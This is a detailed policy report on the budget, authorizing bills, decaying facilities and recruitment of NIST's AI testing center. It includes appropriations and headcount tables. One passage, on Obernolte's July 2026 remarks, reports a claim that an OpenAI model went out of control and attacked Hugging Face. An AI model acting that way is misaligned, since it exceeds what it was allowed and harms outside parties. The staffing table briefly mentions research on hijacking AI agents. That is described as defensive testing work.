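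Other agencies could also pay the center to test models under the Economy Act, a 1930s law that lets one federal agency buy services from another at cost. The Defense Department, for instance, might pay for an evaluation of a model it wanted to use. This would bring in some money and show that other agencies valued the center's work. But those agencies would choose which models the staff tested, and the center couldn't build up a surplus for its own research because it would recover only its costs. Agencies can also lend staff to the center without charge, or the center can temporarily borrow people from universities and nonprofits.

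IFP presents the Nonrecurring Expenses Fund and paid evaluations as options but cites no case of the department having used either for the center. It considers paid evaluations and borrowed staff too small to sustain even its limited, $26 million version. The only outside money the unit is known to have received is the $10 million award, and NIST must return at least part of it.

#### A foundation for NIST

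Private money would require a new law. The EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept gifts from companies and philanthropies to support NIST's work. IFP supports the bill and suggests the foundation could pay for large fellowship programs and partnerships with industry, which are hard to run under federal rules. The center would still need appropriations for its core work.

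Donations to the foundation could create a conflict of interest, because the companies with the most money and the strongest interest in AI testing are the ones whose models the center tests. A donation from one of them for a fellowship program might be harmless, but it would leave the center partly indebted to a company it is supposed to assess impartially. Keeping the foundation's money away from evaluations would reduce the problem, but the foundation would then do little for the center's most expensive work.

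Members introduced the EPIC Act in the previous Congress and again in the current one. IFP called its passage uncertain in 2026, and there was no sign by early December that Congress had enacted it.

### What a statute would change

Congress has never formally authorized the unit, as FedScoop noted in its coverage of the June 2026 draft bill. A statute could protect the unit from reorganization by a commerce secretary, among other benefits.

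The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the text that Obernolte prepared for introduction in June, would give the secretary three months to appoint a director and give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy. It would also require the secretary to report the center's budget to two congressional committees every year, so outsiders would no longer need to reconstruct it from explanatory statements and budget tables.

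The bill would also exempt information a developer gives the center from public records requests and bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate that developer. The center depends on voluntary cooperation, and a company has little reason to reveal a model's weaknesses if a regulator or a competitor can then obtain them. With these protections, however, the public might never learn about some of those weaknesses.

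An authorization could also limit the unit's funding, since House rules let members object to an appropriation above the authorized level. The House often waives such objections, but a low authorized figure gives opponents of a larger budget something to cite.

### The first attempts, in 2024

Members of both chambers tried to write the institute into law in its first full year. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, who had signed the letter asking for the institute's first $10 million, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Commerce Committee approved in July 2024. In the House, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the Science Committee approved in September, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*.

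The House bill would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", leaving "safety" out of the name nine months before Lutnick did. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, still described the center's task as research on AI "robustness, resilience, and safety" in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*. He argued that American standards would help ensure that AI developed around the world reflected American values. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, which left Lutnick free to reorganize the institute five months later without asking Congress.

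Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in 2026 as S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Briefly's *Tech bills of the week* reports that the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the center's 2025 rebranding. The bill would establish the center within NIST (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would also set up a consortium of outside organizations, a program of shared testing environments, and prize competitions for AI research, according to the summary on the unofficial site congress.wiki (*Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). Most of its provisions are voluntary for companies. The bill had apparently not reached a full Senate vote by December.

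### The Great American AI Act and its $100 million

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would authorize $100 million a year for the center for fiscal 2027 through 2029, ten times the 2026 ceiling. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the draft as appropriating the money, but the text only authorizes it.

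The draft would also let the center charge fees to large AI developers and to the private auditors that it would license to inspect them. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them without further appropriation, up to the cost of the center's work under the act. This would be a bigger change than the $100 million because, for the first time, the unit could pay some of its staff during a stopgap or after a cut without waiting for Congress.

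The draft would also give the center a very different job, with 27 duties for its director, from testing foreign models to compiling a list of occupations that need AI training. The center would license the auditors, read their reports, refer possible violations to the attorney general and receive confidential reports of serious safety incidents. Some of the $100 million would therefore pay for new regulatory work, so the sum isn't comparable with an estimate of what the center needs for its present tasks. The section on the center would expire three years after enactment.

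Most of the reported objections were to other parts of the draft. The draft would block states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labor also opposed it, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI found it inadequate too, according to the law firm McGuireWoods's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which could threaten the bill's passage because it relies on Democratic votes.

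Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the sponsors wanted comments on the draft before they introduced a bill. The sponsors then moved parts of the draft separately, and the center's money changed considerably in the process.

### A smaller bill with an unsettled figure

Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on June 18, two weeks after the draft. His cosponsors included Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chairs the House Science Committee, and the Democrat Valerie Foushee. The bill covers only the center, which it would rename the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, a fifth of the draft's annual sum and $7 million less than Trump requested for 2027. It would also limit the center to 15 experts hired under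 special pay rules.

The bill denies the center any power to regulate. It allows, but doesn't require, the commerce secretary to study whether the center should leave NIST and become a separate agency. The section would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, the authority would end in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the section authorizes money.

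The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25. According to Roll Call, the main dispute was over the amount. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit of 15 experts. Babin supported a higher figure but did not want a fight over it to endanger the bill, and he promised to settle the number later.

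The House Science Committee gave the center more to do without raising the $20 million authorization. Its list of amendments includes two adopted by voice vote, one on standards for AI agents and one on research into explaining how models reach their outputs.

Obernolte raised the center's funding again on July 22, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified before the committee. Obernolte said the center needed "closer to $100 million a year". He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kratsios replied that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", and explained that the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more in the private sector.

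Kratsios endorsed more money but not Obernolte's $100 million. The administration requested $27 million, and Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios told the same hearing that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. Obernolte hasn't published a breakdown of his figure. It is somewhat above the $84 million that IFP estimates for a fully equipped center, so it isn't outlandish. But funding it from the House committee's 2027 total for NIST's laboratories would take about 14 percent of that total.

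### The FRONTIER Act leaves the center out

The day after that hearing, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a second part of their draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which covers oversight of leading AI developers, including safety plans, independent audits and incident reports. The June draft assigned this work to the center, but the new bill assigns it to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that doesn't yet exist.

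*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the bill never mentions the center, authorizes no appropriation, grants no special hiring authority and allows only narrow fees. The new office would start without staff and have 180 days to write most of the rules. The analysis is critical of the center's condition but still argues that using it would have been quicker. That seems right, but the sponsors may have wanted to keep the center's voluntary testing separate from enforcement, since companies might be less candid with an office that could refer them for prosecution. Even so, the bill would need to provide for enforcement staff.

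| | June draft | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | The center | The center, within NIST | New under secretary |
| Authorized per year | $100 million, 2027–2029 | $20 million, 2027–2032 | None |
| Fees from companies | Up to the cost of the work | None | Narrow |
| Regulatory role | Licenses auditors, refers violations | None | Writes rules, licenses auditors |
| Last known step | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Committee approval, June 2026 | Referred to committees, July 2026 |

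Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for a larger NIST budget, thought the new bill was better than the draft but still needed major changes, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates. The bill, H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

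H.R. 9363 had the easier path because the committee backed it unanimously, but there was no sign by early December that the full House had voted on it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, her office also said she hoped the House would take up the committee's bills before the end of this Congress. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that by mid-September some House Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards.

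If Congress doesn't enact these bills by January 3, 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The sponsors' best chance before then is probably to attach the center's authorization to a larger bill that Congress feels obliged to pass. Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, as part of that year's defense bill.

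## NIST's buildings and the facilities account

The account that pays for NIST's buildings, Construction of Research Facilities (CRF), has been short of money for decades. Journalists and advocates of a larger AI unit have cited leaks and power failures on NIST's campuses as a sign that the agency has too little money for its AI work. The buildings are in bad condition, but the AI unit's offices are now elsewhere, and most of the evidence that the buildings hinder its work is indirect.

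### The condition of the two campuses

NIST has two main campuses. Construction of the larger one, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, began in 1961. The smaller one, in Boulder, Colorado, dates from the 1950s. Some staff there still work in "temporary" buildings that were construction offices at the time, according to the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023). At Congress's direction, NIST commissioned the study from a committee of a dozen outside members.

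The committee found that 63 percent of NIST's research facilities and 69 percent of its other facilities failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. Leaks and floods had destroyed an electron microscope and ruined a Kibble balance, an instrument that helped redefine the unit of mass in 2019, according to Blatt's *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (2023), the press release for the study. Power failures wrecked another electron microscope, worth $6 million. Researchers lost tens of thousands of working hours to outages at Boulder alone between August 2019 and April 2020.

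Staff told the committee that bad facilities cut their efficiency by 10 to 40 percent, typically 20 percent. These estimates may be high, since they came from people who wanted better laboratories. But even a 5 percent loss across NIST's $857.2 million laboratory budget for fiscal 2024 would come to about $43 million, more than the agency had for repairs that year.

Most of the committee's examples come from laboratories that need steady temperature, humidity and power. Visiting scientists from other measurement institutes were regularly amazed that NIST got such good results in bad facilities, according to Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST's crumbling facilities*.

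In March 2024, the day before Schumer announced the institute's first $10 million, The Washington Post published an investigation of NIST's campuses that connected the buildings to AI policy. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees and Biden administration officials, some anonymously. They described black mold, leaks, floods, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet and minimal staffing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. VentureBeat's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million* (2024) cited the investigation as evidence that NIST lacked the money for its new AI duties. Data Center Knowledge contrasted the agency's AI duties with the state of its buildings in the headline *This Agency Is Tasked With Keeping AI Safe. Its Offices Are Crumbling*.

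NIST's buildings were decaying long before the institute existed. NIST's outside advisory committee called the state of facility funding "alarming" in 2002. A few years later, NIST's *FY2009 Safety, Capacity, Maintenance and Major Repairs* described a dramatic rise in failures of piping and air-handling systems. By 2023, NIST's risk office had ranked the buildings as the top risk to the agency's mission for at least five years. In March 2023, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told a scientific conference that her staff worked in facilities "decaying and flooding every day", as quoted in Research Professional News' *National Institute of Standards and Technology director raises concerns* (2023).

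### What Congress has provided

Money for outside projects inflates the facilities account's total, as it does NIST's overall budget. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Gates and Szakal and from Szakal's 2024 briefing.

| Fiscal year | NIST's own facilities | Outside projects | Account total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, enacted | 130.0 | 332.3 | 462.3 |
| 2024, enacted | 87.8 | 80.2 | 168.0 |
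| 2025, requested | 311.5 | 0.0 | 311.5 |
| 2025, enacted | 87.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| 2026, enacted | 128.0 | 257.9 | 385.9 |
| 2027, requested | 87.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| 2027, House committee | 87.8 | 0.0 | 87.8 |

From fiscal 2023 through 2026, Congress provided $433.6 million for NIST's own facilities and $670.4 million for outside projects. The money for outside projects would have covered about two-thirds of a $1 billion repair backlog. The National Academies committee urged NIST and the Commerce Department to look for ways to stop such diversions. That may be hard, since members of Congress who add money for a building in their own state would not necessarily vote the same sum for Gaithersburg.

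Biden's fiscal 2025 request was the only serious attempt to catch up. It included $133.2 million for maintenance and major repairs and $178.3 million to modernize the building where NIST does the radiation measurements that mammograms depend on for accuracy. Under the full-year continuing resolution, NIST received 28 percent of the total request.

For fiscal 2026, Congress adopted the Senate's figure of $128.0 million, $40 million more than Trump had requested, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Trump and the House committee both proposed returning to $87.8 million for 2027, but Senate appropriators could push the figure up again in negotiation. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its fiscal 2027 bills on November 12.

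### A backlog of 30 years or more

In fiscal 2024, recurring costs took $54.6 million of the $87.8 million for NIST's own facilities, which left $33.2 million for repairs. Szakal put the backlog of deferred maintenance at more than $1 billion. At $33.2 million a year, NIST would need about 30 years to clear $1 billion, if nothing else broke and prices stayed the same.

The backlog will probably grow in that time. Kent Rochford, who served on the National Academies committee, put it at $834 million in February 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. Szakal's figure of more than $1 billion was also for fiscal 2023. Either the backlog grew by a fifth within months or the two figures were calculated differently.

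The committee also conditionally endorsed a draft NIST plan to spend $120 million to $150 million a year on maintenance and repairs for at least 12 years, just to stop the buildings from getting worse. It suspected that even this was too little. A budget of $87.8 million is $32 million to $62 million less than the plan calls for, so the backlog would probably keep growing, which makes thirty years a minimum.

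If recurring costs stayed near $54 million, the 2026 appropriation left NIST about $74 million for repairs, more than twice the 2024 sum. At that rate, NIST could clear $1 billion of repairs in under 14 years. The 2027 request would reverse that increase. It sets aside $53.8 million for annual operating costs and leaves $34.0 million for a short list of projects, including $8.6 million for building controls in one advanced laboratory, $7.7 million for heating and cooling, and $5.5 million each for elevators and emergency repairs.

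Repairs alone would not make NIST's 1960s laboratories suitable for current research, so NIST drafted a separate plan for 30 construction and renovation projects costing $5.125 billion in 2022 dollars. The committee recommended $300 million to $400 million a year for at least 12 years. Even at $400 million a year, reaching the total would take almost 13 years. Congress provided nothing for major construction on NIST's own campuses in fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026, and neither of the 2027 proposals in the table includes money for it.

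### Where the AI unit works

According to NIST, the unit's staff work in person at offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. The San Francisco office may also help it recruit. Neither office is on the Gaithersburg or Boulder campus, so a burst pipe on those campuses wouldn't damage the unit's offices. NIST's description dates from 2026, and it is less clear where the institute's first employees worked in 2024, when the Post described the mold and blackouts.

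The unit's work also depends less on buildings than most of NIST's does. Testing whether a model can find software flaws mainly requires computers and a good network connection, whereas measuring mass requires a vibration-free room with stable humidity. A study of whether AI helps people carry out biological experiments could be an exception if participants worked in a real laboratory.

Bad buildings could still slow the unit down by disrupting the work of other NIST scientists. The unit's chemical and biological team works with experts elsewhere in government, and NIST's own scientists are an obvious source of help. The National Academies committee found that unstable temperature and humidity had prevented NIST from making critical measurements in biotechnology. Scientists with failing equipment probably have less time to help a neighboring unit, but there is no documented case of this delaying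 an AI evaluation.

### Power, networks and computing

At the time of the National Academies study, NIST's Boulder campus lost power about once a month. Gaithersburg's central utility plant could not supply backup power to the laboratories, and NIST had to shut down that campus's leaking steam and water system for several weeks in the summer of 2022.

The office that maintains NIST's buildings also maintains its computer network, using the same account. The committee found that the network also had a significant maintenance backlog and called including the network in the construction budget "burdensome". Biden's 2025 request included money to modernize the network for "future data and computing demands", but Congress didn't enact the increase.

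NIST's public description of the unit covers its teams and offices but not the location of its computers, so the effect of a power outage on AI testing is again an inference. If the unit runs its tests on machines at Gaithersburg, an outage there could stop an evaluation in the short period before a company releases a model. The outage might interrupt email and shared files but not the tests if the unit rents cloud computers instead.

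The lack of a highly secure computing facility may matter more. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, argues that the center needs one. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a foreign government could try to steal. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with 200,000 in a cluster belonging to the AI company xAI. Securing the facility would be the hard part, because its core would have no connection to outside networks and would have to withstand attacks by other states.

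The memo estimates that setting up its whole expanded center, including this facility, would cost $155 million to $275 million, or 1.8 to 3.1 times the $87.8 million that Trump requested for NIST's own facilities in 2027. NIST could not fund such a project without separate money from Congress. The memo proposes that the center start more cheaply by borrowing classified computing from the Energy Department's laboratories. Fixing the roofs and pipes at Gaithersburg would not provide the kind of facility the memo calls for, which NIST would have to build or borrow.

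### Competition for one agency's money

Buildings and AI research draw on different NIST accounts, and NIST can't reprogram money from one to the other, so a dollar for roofs isn't necessarily a dollar less for AI testing. The two can still compete, because Congress funds both in the same bill and NIST's leaders have to decide how hard to push for each.

In recent budgets, the total that Congress is willing to give NIST seems to matter more than any direct competition for money between repairs and research. In fiscal 2024, Congress cut funding for both NIST's own facilities (by $42.2 million) and its laboratories (by $33.3 million). In 2026, it gave more to the facilities and slightly less to the laboratories. Trump's 2027 request would cut funding for both while enlarging the AI unit.

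According to the National Academies committee, NIST pays to run its buildings with an internal tax on its spending on research and other activities, and this tax had covered a growing share of the cost over 20 years. It is unclear whether NIST taxes the AI unit, or at what rate. If it taxes the unit like its other programs, part of the unit's $11.0 million base helps run buildings that its staff don't work in.

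The best evidence that NIST's general shortage of money affected staffing is Locascio's testimony to the House Science Committee in May 2024. *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reports that NIST had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and pared back some programs after its 2024 cut. The AI Safety Institute was trying to build a staff in the same months, but Taylor does not report whether the freeze applied to it. These measures were a response to NIST's whole budget, of which the buildings were one part.

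The unit's budget is too small to have caused the repair problem or to solve it. If NIST closed the unit and spent the full $11.0 million on repairs each year, it would still need about 90 years to clear a $1 billion backlog. The planned increase of $16 million to $17 million is larger relative to the repair budget, at about half of what the 2027 request would leave for repairs. Employees who work under leaking roofs may well resent the increase, even if the money comes from another account.

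### The debate over NIST as host

Few critics of placing the unit at NIST have based their argument on the state of NIST's buildings. The Federation of American Scientists memo comes closest, listing the "crumbling" offices and precarious funding among the center's weaknesses, but it still proposes to enlarge the center within the Commerce Department and build on what NIST already has.

Others worried that the institute would harm NIST. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, argued that NIST owes its influence to a reputation for neutral measurement, and that judging individual AI systems would give companies and political groups a reason to lobby for the results they wanted. As an early sign of trouble, McBride cited anonymous reports that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher,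 as the institute's head of AI safety. Frank Lucas, then chairman of the House Science Committee, worried that new duties would distract a small agency from its core programs.

McBride still wrote that NIST was probably a good home for the institute. Kratsios took a similar view in July 2025. He thought the institute had lost its way under Biden by testing for existential risks, but he wanted NIST to return to standards and the science of measuring AI models. Both objected to how NIST might use the institute, and a new host could make the same mistakes.

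A more serious argument for moving the center is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. For this reason, some members of Congress have discussed the Energy, War and State departments as alternatives, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Energy Department also has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would only have taken the center out of NIST, keeping it in Commerce.

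Moving CAISI to another department would not guarantee it better buildings. According to the American Institute of Physics, a White House assessment rated about half of federal research facilities as in "poor or critical condition" and nearly 40 percent of the Energy Department's as substandard. The Energy Department's advantage is its secure computing, which CAISI could use through an agreement without changing departments.

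NIST also has unusual political protection. "There's a lot of Republicans who are fans of NIST," the policy analyst Dean Ball told Bloomberg Government in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, adding that many Democrats are too. That support has brought little money for the unit or the buildings, but it may have helped the institute survive a change of president. A new agency would have to build its own support, and would also need its own lawyers, contracting staff and personnel office.

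Transformer did not expect the unit to leave NIST soon. The White House has since formed closer ties with the unit, which formally remains part of NIST. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that some critics fear political appointees will alter or suppress the unit's findings, while others think the attention could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

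## Recruitment, pay and headcount

NIST publishes no regular count of the unit's staff. At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a person, the $10 million that Congress allowed for fiscal 2026 would pay for at most about 28 people, with nothing left for computing. Trump's freeze on federal hiring, which lasted most of 2025, also limited hiring, as did pay rules that keep most federal engineers below $200,000. After the freeze, NIST advertised posts on all six of the unit's teams, but by September 30, 2026, its careers page listed every team as not hiring.

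### Where the staff came from

The institute started with no staff of its own. Its first two leaders, named in February 2024, came from inside the government. The director had been a White House economic adviser, and the chief technology officer was already NIST's chief AI adviser, according to NIST (2024). In April, the commerce secretary named five more leaders. NIST lists their posts in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

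Transfers like these are quick because the person already works for the government and knows its procedures. But moving an expert from a NIST laboratory to the AI unit doesn't increase the agency's total staff. The unit needed people from outside to grow, and some of them could join without becoming federal employees.

NIST relies heavily on people it doesn't employ. In December 2024 it had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Bloomberg Government. The AI unit also brings in people this way. NIST's December 2025 call for candidates, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, listed guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits alongside federal jobs. A guest researcher usually stays on a home institution's payroll, so the unit gets the work without paying a full federal salary but has less control over how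 long the person stays.

The unit's Applied Systems team takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, a National Academies fellowship scheme for early-career researchers. It has application rounds in February and August. NIST also brings in researchers through universities under its Professional Research Experience Program (PREP). In August 2026, George Washington University advertised a PREP post for a scientist to develop and evaluate AI agents (NIST's *PREP Research Associate*, 2026), though it may have been for another part of NIST.

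The unit can also borrow staff from other agencies or from outside the government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, a state government or an eligible nonprofit can lend someone for up to two years, extendable to four, and the agency can repay some or all of the salary. Companies don't qualify, so an AI developer can't lend the unit an engineer this way. This avoids a conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who know the most about advanced models.

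Some outside experts contribute without joining the center. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) describes a task force on national security risks that the center leads, with members from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The center also had research or data agreements with outside testers such as METR and SecureBio, and with universities and think tanks. These partners can supply skills that a small center can't keep in-house, especially in biology and classified work. But they have their own priorities, and center staff have to manage the arrangements.

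### Two hiring freezes

Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reports that NIST also let go of students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards during its 2024 hiring freeze. Locascio told lawmakers that the agency was on track to meet its deadlines under Biden's AI order, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute.

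The 2025 hiring freeze applied even where an agency had money to hire. On January 20, Trump stopped federal agencies from filling vacant civilian posts or creating new ones, with exceptions for areas such as national security and public safety. He extended the freeze in April and again in July. On October 15 he replaced it with a requirement that a committee of senior officials at each agency approve most new hires.

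The hiring freeze lasted almost nine months. It is unclear whether the institute got an exception on national security grounds. Without one, it could not have hired from outside the government to replace people who left. The administration was also dismissing newer federal employees that year. NIST could still move staff between its own offices, including from its laboratories to the institute.

The freeze probably helps explain why NIST left about a quarter of its fiscal 2025 AI appropriation uncommitted at the end of the year.

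### Six teams and a burst of hiring

In December 2025, seven weeks after the freeze ended, the center was recruiting again. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* describes an opening for an AI research scientist, with applications accepted from December 4 to December 29. NIST posted that description on December 19, ten days before the deadline. The same day, it published its broader call for candidates and promised to engage "a wide range of AI experts" over the coming months.

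Notices for the other five teams appeared around the same time. Some are undated, but all use the name CAISI, which the unit dropped by September 30, 2026.

| Team | Main work | Post advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Finding ways to hijack or mislead AI agents; writing security guidelines | Research engineers and scientists |
| Applied Systems | Measuring how AI performs in real workplaces, including its effect on productivity | AI research scientist |
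| Chem/Bio | Testing what models can do in chemistry and biology | Biologist to lead evaluations of language models |
| Cyber | Testing whether models can find and exploit software flaws | Specialist to connect tests with real attackers' methods |
| Frontier Assessment | Comparing American and foreign models; testing models before release | Member of technical staff |
| Partnerships | Managing agreements with companies; developing guidelines and standards | Computer scientist |

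NIST advertised at least five of these posts under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. In ordinary federal hiring, officials rate and rank applicants and give veterans preference. NIST explains in its Agent Security notice that direct hire skips both steps and that every applicant who meets the minimum qualifications is referred to the hiring official. This should shorten the process, though NIST doesn't report how long it took.

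Agent Security applicants needed a year of specialized experience, paid or unpaid, which could be in building AI software, researching attacks on machine learning, or cybersecurity. A degree could not replace that experience. The Partnerships team accepted a doctorate or three years of graduate study as an alternative to experience, according to NIST. For the Chem/Bio post, NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* asked for someone who could apply biological expertise to tests of AI systems.

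The unit requires US citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers working in the United States, and its in-person rule excludes people who won't move to Washington or San Francisco. New employees in such posts must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days, and federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. A recruit from an AI company might have to sell valuable shares in that company or stay out of tests of its models.

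The jobs were not especially secure either, though job security is one of the usual attractions of federal work and one of the few that could offset a large pay cut. NIST could extend the appointments for up to four years without a new competition, which suggests they were fixed-term. It could also require a one-year trial period, after which the employee would lose the job unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. NIST set the same terms for Frontier Assessment.

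The hiring round seems to have been difficult. In March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisers how it could "accelerate partnerships and recruitment of talented AI researchers." In November, the careers page still listed all six teams as not hiring, and the only opening it mentioned was the postdoctoral program.

NIST gives no reason for the change. It may have filled the posts, although ABC News reported in November that the unit had lost staff. It may also have lacked the money to hire. NIST last updated the page on the final day of fiscal 2026, and the government began the new fiscal year on a continuing resolution, with no decision on the 34 new positions NIST had requested. The teams may have stopped hiring before then, since NIST could have updated the page mainly to change the unit's name.

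### The pay ceiling

The research scientist post of December 2025 paid between $120,579 and $195,200 a year. NIST has its own pay system, in which employees move through broad pay bands according to performance. The bands give managers more freedom in setting salaries than the General Schedule, the government's main pay scale, but the ordinary maximum was the same, since $195,200 was also the top General Schedule salary in Washington that year.

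The pay limit rose slightly in 2026. A job-board copy of NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* lists a range of $121,785 to $197,200 for a post in San Francisco. Both ends are about 1 percent higher than in the December vacancy, an increase of $2,000 at the top.

The gap with private-sector pay is a particular problem in San Francisco, where the unit has to recruit near the offices of the leading AI companies. Kratsios acknowledged the gap in his July 2026 testimony but didn't say how large it was. For Frontier Assessment, NIST used the title "Member of Technical Staff", which is common at AI companies and may make the job easier to recognize.

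IFP thinks the center will have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the ordinary maximum. It says the center could do this through NIST's special categories for senior scientists and senior specialists, or through the excepted service, which covers federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules. The senior categories allow only a limited increase, because their government-wide maximum in 2025 was $225,700, 16 percent above the General Schedule limit.

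H.R. 9363 would allow at most 15 specially paid experts. That limit would hardly matter in an office of 28 people, since more than half the staff could be paid this way. It would matter much more if Congress funded the larger center that the bill's sponsor wants.

Pay isn't decisive for everyone. The unit offers early access to some unreleased models and a chance to advise the government on them, and an engineer may value a few years of that experience. This probably helps more with recruitment than with retention, because after two years at the unit an engineer knows more about testing models and is worth more to the companies that build them.

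### How many people the money could buy

IFP estimates that an employee with a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000. It multiplies the salary by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, which gives $351,360. IFP based the multiplier on NIST's 2025 budget, in which the laboratories' internal operating costs, excluding research contracts, grants and contracted services, were 1.78 times salaries.

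At $350,000 a person, the $10 million appropriation pays for at most 28 people. The unit's actual headcount may differ, because borrowed staff and guest researchers may cost it almost nothing and the Technology Modernization Fund award added money for a time. Salaries also affect the figure. If everyone earned the $120,579 minimum from the December vacancy, the same multiplier would give a cost of about $217,000 a person, and $10 million would pay for 46 people.

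An office of 28 AI testers would also need computing and contractors. IFP therefore adds 10 percent to staff costs for other overhead, then 10 percent of that total for contracts and 8 percent for computing. These additions raise the cost per person from $350,000 to about $454,000. The table shows headcount at both figures, rounded down to whole people.

| Annual budget | People at $350,000, staff costs only | People at $454,000, with overhead, contracts and computing |
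|---|---|---|
| $10.0 million, the 2026 ceiling | 28 | 22 |
| $11.0 million, NIST's 2026 base | 31 | 24 |
| $15.0 million, House committee for 2027 | 42 | 33 |
| $27.1 million, request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84.0 million, IFP's fully equipped center | 240 | 185 |

The House committee's $15.0 million would support fewer people than the table shows, because NIST would also have to pay for the grant program on chip security.

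NIST's plans suggest that the higher cost of $454,000 per person is realistic. The agency requested $16.053 million to expand the center, including 34 new positions, and at that cost the money would pay for 35 people. The match is partly a coincidence, since NIST planned to spend most of the first year's increase on contracts, services and equipment. But NIST and IFP reached similar costs per person by different methods, and both allowed for far more than salaries.

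IFP applies one rate to everybody, which it acknowledges is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior technical experts. These errors partly cancel out, but they would matter more if the unit tried to match company pay for a few specialists. Raising five salaries by $100,000 each could use more than 5 percent of a $10 million budget once benefits are included.

### The public figures

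Published staffing figures often cover only part of the unit or include people outside it. The figures below come from official documents and named news reports.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2 | Leaders named | NIST |
| April 2024 | 7 | Leaders named, including the first 2 | NIST |
| December 2024 | 3,400, plus about 3,500 guests, students and postdocs | All of NIST | Bloomberg Government |
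| Fiscal 2027 request | 34 | New positions proposed for the center | NIST |

None of these figures is a headcount for the unit. The seven leaders are a minimum for spring 2024 only if all five new appointees had started work, and the announcement left out technical staff and people on loan. The 34 positions are additions that Congress hasn't funded. They can't be added to the 28 people in IFP's cost example to get a staff of 62, because the 28 is a calculated figure, not a count of staff.

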